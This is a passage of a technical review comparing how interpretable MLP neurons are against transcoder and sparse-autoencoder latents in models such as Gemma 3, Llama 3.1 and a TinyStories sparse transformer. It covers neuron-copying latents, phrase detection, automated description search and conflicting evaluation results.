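Many latents closely match a single neuron instead of mixing several. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In the Gemma 3 family, neuron features make up a minority of each dictionary but a large share of its activity.

| Model | Share of latents, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, second half of the model |
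|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The first two columns of figures are for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with a cut-off of 0.6. The last column averages the later half of the layers, with a cut-off of 0.7. The increase with model size largely disappears in the last column, so the higher figures depend partly on the layer and the cut-off. Across the 13 open-source transcoders in the study, the share of activations in the second half ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds 50% in seven.

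The two kinds of share differ so much because neuron features fire more often. In the layer of the 4B model, the average neuron feature fires about 12 times as often as the average other latent, excluding latents that never fire.

Ye and colleagues found fewer matches in Gemma 2 2B, using a stricter similarity cut-off of 0.9 and comparing only output directions. Of the 16,384 transcoder latents, 527 (3.2%) matched a neuron, and 66% had no neuron with a similarity above 0.3. A human reader found a recognisable pattern in 23 of 50 matched units, but in only 9 of 50 neurons that resembled no latent. The neurons that a transcoder copies seem to be more interpretable than the others.

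A neuron feature is also more selective than the neuron it copies. In Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, counting the neuron as firing only when it ranks among the top 32. Yet the strength of the neuron's activation usually predicts very well whether the neuron feature fires, so the feature behaves roughly like the neuron with a higher threshold. If the feature scores higher than its neuron, the reason may simply be that it doesn't fire on the neuron's weaker activations. That would explain why neurons do well when the test also excludes those activations.

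Neuron features also affect what an average score means. If a share $p$ of the units in the average are copies, the latents' score is

$$\bar{s} = p\, s_{\text{copy}} + (1 - p)\, s_{\text{other}}$$

In the 4B layer, the share of latents that copy a neuron, $p$, is 0.09 if every latent counts equally, as in a random sample, and 0.64 if latents are weighted by how often they activate. The usual comparison of random latents with random neurons therefore mostly measures latents that resemble no neuron and rarely fire. An average weighted by activity would mostly measure copies, and might show a smaller gap between latent and neuron scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not score copies and other latents separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

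In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations that come from neuron features rises from near zero in early layers to over 50% in the middle of the model. If copies narrow the score gap between neurons and latents, the gap should be wider in early layers, where there are few copies. The sort evaluation used layer 22 of 34, which is probably a layer that favours neurons.

### Do the other latents reflect the model?

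Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that latents that do not copy neurons are less closely connected to what the MLP computes. Their first evidence comes from training the same transcoder twice with different random starting weights. In a version with 262,000 latents that kept the 64 most active ones on each token, about 20,400 latents reappeared in the second run, and 62% of these were neuron features.

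The pattern does not hold for every kind of dictionary. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, 67,000 latents reappeared. Only about 13,000 of its latents were neuron features, so at least 80% of the stable latents were not. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge this large stable group but do not explain it. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also use JumpReLU.

The second piece of evidence is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the MLP's input affect its output. At layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the real MLP. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other latents together reached only about 0.05. This comparison concerns small changes to the input and does not test the effect of switching a latent off.

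The experiments with scrambled and random models suggest that a latent can have a clear description even if it corresponds to nothing in the MLP. A high score for the other latents is therefore compatible with Shabalin and Piotrowski's argument and does not settle whether those latents help explain the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also revisited the trade-off that Ameisen and colleagues described. When they replaced each MLP's output with the contribution of its top-k neurons, the neurons again did worse than transcoders, both at reproducing the output and at preserving the model's predictions. They then trained a single matrix to correct the neurons' combined output in each layer. With this correction, neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders, though they still reproduced the output less accurately. Part of the matrix's training aimed directly at preserving the predictions.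 The transcoders apparently received no such additional training, which may partly explain the reversal.

### Word pairs that neurons miss

Latents clearly do better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they found the unit that best distinguished the full phrase from text with only one of its two words. They checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that most strongly activated that unit.

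For the Gemma Scope transcoders, it did so for 75.6% of phrases, compared with 0.0% for neurons. Combinations of eight neurons could detect the phrases almost perfectly, so the neurons contain the information, but no single neuron specialises in a phrase.

The difference makes sense because such phrases are rare. The test required each phrase to occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens, or three times per million. A neuron active on 0.31% of tokens fires about 3,100 times per million. It would fire far less often if it responded only to one such phrase, whereas a large dictionary has room for latents that rarely fire. The dictionary also has 262,000 latents per layer, compared with 20,480 sign-split neurons, which makes a good match more likely.

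This advantage depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the best unit's top passage contained the phrase for 21.7% of phrases with a transcoder trained to learn features at several levels of detail, 2.6% with an ordinary top-k transcoder, and 0.6% with neurons. Neurons also match phrases more often in some models than in others. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token. The best neurons in those small MLPs matched 20.1% of phrases. Having many rarely used neurons may give a model some of the specialised units that dictionaries provide.

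Neurons can do well on other tests without having clear meanings. On 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment and programming languages, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best latent in all eight models tested. But a neuron can be useful for a task because it happens to correlate with the concept, even if it activates most strongly on something else, so it may still get a poor explanation score.

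### What better descriptions can do

A neuron's score also depends on how well the explainer describes it. Choi and colleagues, at the non-profit research lab Transluce, show this with five descriptions of a single neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The description "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Researchers using the first description would have counted an interpretable neuron as nearly uninterpretable.

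Their method exploits this variation:

1. An explainer writes many descriptions of a neuron, based on different selections of its strongest passages.
2. A small language model, trained for the purpose, uses each description to simulate the neuron's activations on other text.
3. The description with the highest simulation score wins.
4. The researchers train a new explainer on the winning descriptions, so that it writes better ones from the start.

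For the final database, the new explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions for each sign of each neuron, and the best one was kept. The database covers all 458,752 neurons in the model, at about $0.046 per neuron. The average simulation score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

The margin over human-written descriptions may be slightly too large. The simulator was trained on descriptions written by the explainer, so it may work better with that style than with a human's. The scores also provide little information about weak activations, because the test used the 20 passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. Choi and colleagues note that some of the behaviour they want to understand depends on activations below the strongest.

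Searching for the highest score can also produce descriptions that score well on one test without describing the neuron better overall, as Puri and colleagues' purity results for the same model suggest. Transluce continued to work with neurons and produced the study by Arora and colleagues.

The same search would probably improve latents' scores as well, so it would narrow the gap only if neurons' scores improved more. That may happen under simulation with top passages, since an explainer has to find the one theme that a neuron's strongest activations share. A fair test would give both kinds of unit the same number of attempts.

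### Training a model to have clearer neurons

All the neurons so far come from models that their developers trained without regard to interpretability. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead limited the number of active neurons from the start. Their model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Its MLP keeps only the $K$ most active neurons on each token, during training as well as afterwards:

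$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

In the main version, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only eight are active at a time. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. It then classified 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron, which half of them did.

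| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The sparse model's neurons score 0.261 higher than those of a dense model that predicts text equally well. Extra width explains only a small part of this gap, since a dense model as wide as the sparse one scores just 0.062 higher than the first dense model. The test favours strong activations because the active passages were sampled in proportion to activation strength.

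Training a model with a limit on active neurons differs from imposing the limit later. Ye and colleagues raised neuron scores by about 0.06 when they kept only the top ten neurons, but this discarded most of the MLP's output. In the sparse transformer, the eight active neurons produce the whole output. During training, the other weights can adapt to the limit, and individual neurons can specialise.

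The price is a wider network. Across 35 models with different widths and limits, Korznikov and colleagues found that the prediction loss was roughly

$$\mathcal{L} \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the number of residual-stream channels. By this formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The formula comes from tiny models trained on very simple text, so it may not apply to larger ones.

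These results show that neurons can score well, but not how their scores compare with those of latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, but compared them by how closely their directions matched those of the neurons. The output directions of the transcoder's latents had an average similarity of 0.709 to the neurons', compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder's. This fits the finding that transcoders tend to copy neurons, and suggests they do so at least partly because interpretable neurons are good building blocks for the task.

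### Do the new results contradict the old ones?

The studies mostly describe neurons at different levels of activation, and a neuron can have a clear meaning at its peak but several meanings at lower activations. Bricken and colleagues drew examples from the whole activation range and found that latents did better, as did Shabalin and Piotrowski with quantile sampling. Ameisen and colleagues observed that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, which agrees with both the top sampling result and the higher scores of Ye's top-10 neurons.

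The results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to reconcile. EleutherAI's latents for MLP outputs had a median detection score of 0.79, close to the average of 0.817 that Ye and colleagues report. But EleutherAI's top-32 neurons scored only 0.53, while Ye and colleagues' top-10 neurons scored 0.807.

The stricter limit on active neurons can't explain this. When EleutherAI reduced the number of active neurons from 256 to 32, the detection score in Llama did not change. Ye's neurons scored 0.751 without a limit, far above EleutherAI's.

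Part of the difference could come from the test, because even Ye's random network scored 0.656. That score may be high because some of the network's units respond to single tokens, or because the test uses unequal numbers of active and inactive passages, which would raise the score a scorer can get without using the description. Such a high baseline would inflate the scores of weak units and barely change those of good ones. It would not explain why the top-10 neurons score so far above the random network.

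The other likely explanation is that the studies scored different kinds of neuron. Ye and colleagues scored hidden MLP activations, while EleutherAI may have scored residual-stream channels. This explanation is uncertain too, because it would fit EleutherAI's low neuron scores in Llama better than its higher ones in Gemma. Someone could test it by scoring hidden activations, MLP outputs and residual-stream channels from one layer of Llama with the same pipeline, once on the strongest activations and once across the whole range.
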